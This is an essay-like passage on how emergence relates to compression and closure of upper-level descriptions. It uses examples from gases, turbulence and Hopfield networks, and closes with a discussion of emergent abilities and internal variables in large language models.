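Critics of the term "emergence" argue that it is no longer useful when the upper level is close to a full description of the lower level. An upper level is closed if lower-level details cannot improve forecasts of it. This is trivially true when the two levels are identical, and also when the upper level puts every state in a single block. Only the levels in between can be interesting, and the critics think a level near the full description is hardly more interesting than the full description itself.

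Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that emergence requires "a coarse-graining of observables coupled to a compression of the system description", and that the compressed description must still predict. They require compression because emergence matters for making systems far easier to describe, predict and control, and a description as long as the original would not do this. For example, an engineer can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and an economist can forecast a recession without following every worker.

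Other accounts also link emergence to discarding detail. Rizi says that emergence is present when a many-to-one map discards most of the detail but leads to an upper level that can still be used for prediction. The philosopher Jessica Wilson uses the term "weak emergence" differently from Bedau. She says that something weakly emerges from its parts if they compose it and some of the degrees of freedom needed to describe them are not needed to describe the whole. For example, describing the path of a billiard ball does not require the spins of its electrons. Carroll and Parola include one-to-one maps in their broadest category, but they call their example, Newton's mechanics as the low-speed limit of relativity, a "somewhat trivial" case of emergence.

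This is a serious objection to any definition that relies on closure alone. If we rounded the position of every molecule to the nearest nanometre, we would learn nothing by calling the result emergent, even if we could predict later rounded positions fairly well from earlier ones.

### How much compression is enough?

An upper level with very many variables may still leave out nearly everything:

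| System | Lower-level variables | Upper-level variables | Lower-level variables per upper-level variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litre of gas at rest | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2 | 8 × 10²² |
| Cubic centimetre of turbulent water | about 2 × 10²³ | about 10⁹ | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hopfield network with 100 memories | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The turbulent water still has some 200 trillion lower-level variables for each upper-level one. Krakauer and colleagues use fluid dynamics as an example of a parsimonious description that emerges from molecules. They also include the kind of memory that Hopfield described among widely accepted examples of emergence, although it compresses the network only ten to one. Their condition therefore does not limit the number of upper-level variables, and neither does Wilson's, which concerns what drops out.

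An upper level can save work even if the compression does not improve as the system grows. Doubling the volume of turbulent water, with the smallest eddies unchanged, doubles both columns in the table and leaves the ratio the same, but an engineer who simulates the larger volume still avoids tracking its molecules. Doubling the amount of gas does double the ratio, because two variables are still enough. A critic could require the ratio to grow in this way, but then only low-dimensional upper levels would be emergent. That would exclude most of what physicists call effective theories, including the equations of fluid flow.

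There is no natural cut-off between a ratio of ten and a ratio of 200 trillion, so it seems better to report the ratio alongside the test of closure. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) separately checks whether a chosen set of upper-level variables predicts its own future exactly during training, and whether the set has fewer variables than the network has adjustable parameters. When the method was tested on a small network, the upper level had far fewer variables than the network had parameters.

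The lengths of the state and the law both matter. The fluid's upper level compresses the state as well as the law, which has one constant however many eddies there are. The Hopfield network's upper level compresses the state only modestly, and its law still needs 100,000 signs. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger against the network.

### Having many variables and needing them

A large upper level can be trivial even when it compresses the lower level. A hundred separate switches, for example, form a closed level with a hundred variables, but anyone who understands one switch understands them all. The upper level has many variables only because we chose to describe a hundred systems together, and adding another million switches would not make the problem harder.

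When the upper-level variables interact, predicting one depends on knowing the others, as with competing memories in a Hopfield network or eddies in a turbulent fluid. Observers who leave out some of the variables can no longer predict the ones they track.

But whether variables interact can depend on how we choose them. In Callen's row of nine atoms joined by springs, the positions of the atoms depend on one another, but each of the nine patterns of oscillation follows its own law, unaffected by the other eight, so describing the row by its patterns splits one problem into nine easy ones.

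A large upper level is therefore non-trivial only if no change of variables splits it into small, independent pieces. This condition is much harder to check than closure. We can show that a level splits by finding variables that separate it, but if we find none, we may simply have missed them. Barnett and Seth's nine-variable system is an intermediate case. It has a closed group of six variables, in which the first pair is closed on its own but the other four are not, because the pair influences them.

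The condition also answers part of the critics' objection. Rounded molecular positions keep many variables because the rounding discards very little. A Hopfield network has many overlaps because its future depends on which memory it retrieves. Someone who wants only the pressure could round the positions more coarsely and lose little, but merging the overlaps would hide which memory is retrieved, and retrieving a memory is the network's purpose.

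### Language models as a test case

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text, have brought this dispute into computer science. Researchers there often call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some such jumps look gradual when researchers score the answers on a finer scale.

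Krakauer and colleagues argue that neither a jump nor an unexpected ability is evidence of emergence. They want to know whether the network has formed coarse-grained internal variables that explain the ability without reference to the individual weights.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complexity. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as fluids and crystals, complicated behaviour comes from many simple, nearly identical parts. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the parts take in structure from a complicated environment as learning or evolution adjusts each one separately. The upper level of a knowledge-in system may need many variables because its environment is complicated. In the extreme case, a network would store a separate internal variable for every feature of its training data. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence,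 because the network would have compressed nothing.

The neural network OthelloGPT is a small example of what Krakauer and colleagues are looking for. Researchers trained it only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, then found a representation of the board inside it. The board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, so this upper level would have 64 variables. They interact, since a single move can flip discs on many squares. Other researchers think the network instead uses a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

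Larger models seem to need many more variables. Krakauer and colleagues quote a 2025 study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who traced how a language model arrives at its answers. They found that even in fairly simple cases, only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the mechanism faithfully. Krakauer and colleagues take this as a sign of inefficient machinery, but we would also expect it if the model had a genuine upper level with very many variables. We cannot tell which reading is right from the size of the graph.

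Another result that Krakauer and colleagues find persuasive also points towards many variables. Guth and Ménard found that the internal code of image-processing networks changes abruptly as the networks get larger. Before the change, the variance along successive directions falls exponentially, so a few directions hold nearly all of it. Afterwards it falls as a power law, which leaves appreciable variance in many directions. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability, although the new code spreads over more dimensions than the old one.

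To decide between the two readings of the large graph, researchers would need to test a model's internal features for closure. They could record the features at one layer and check whether the layer's full activity predicts the next layer's features better than the recorded features alone do. They would then have to count the features and check whether the model still works without most of them.
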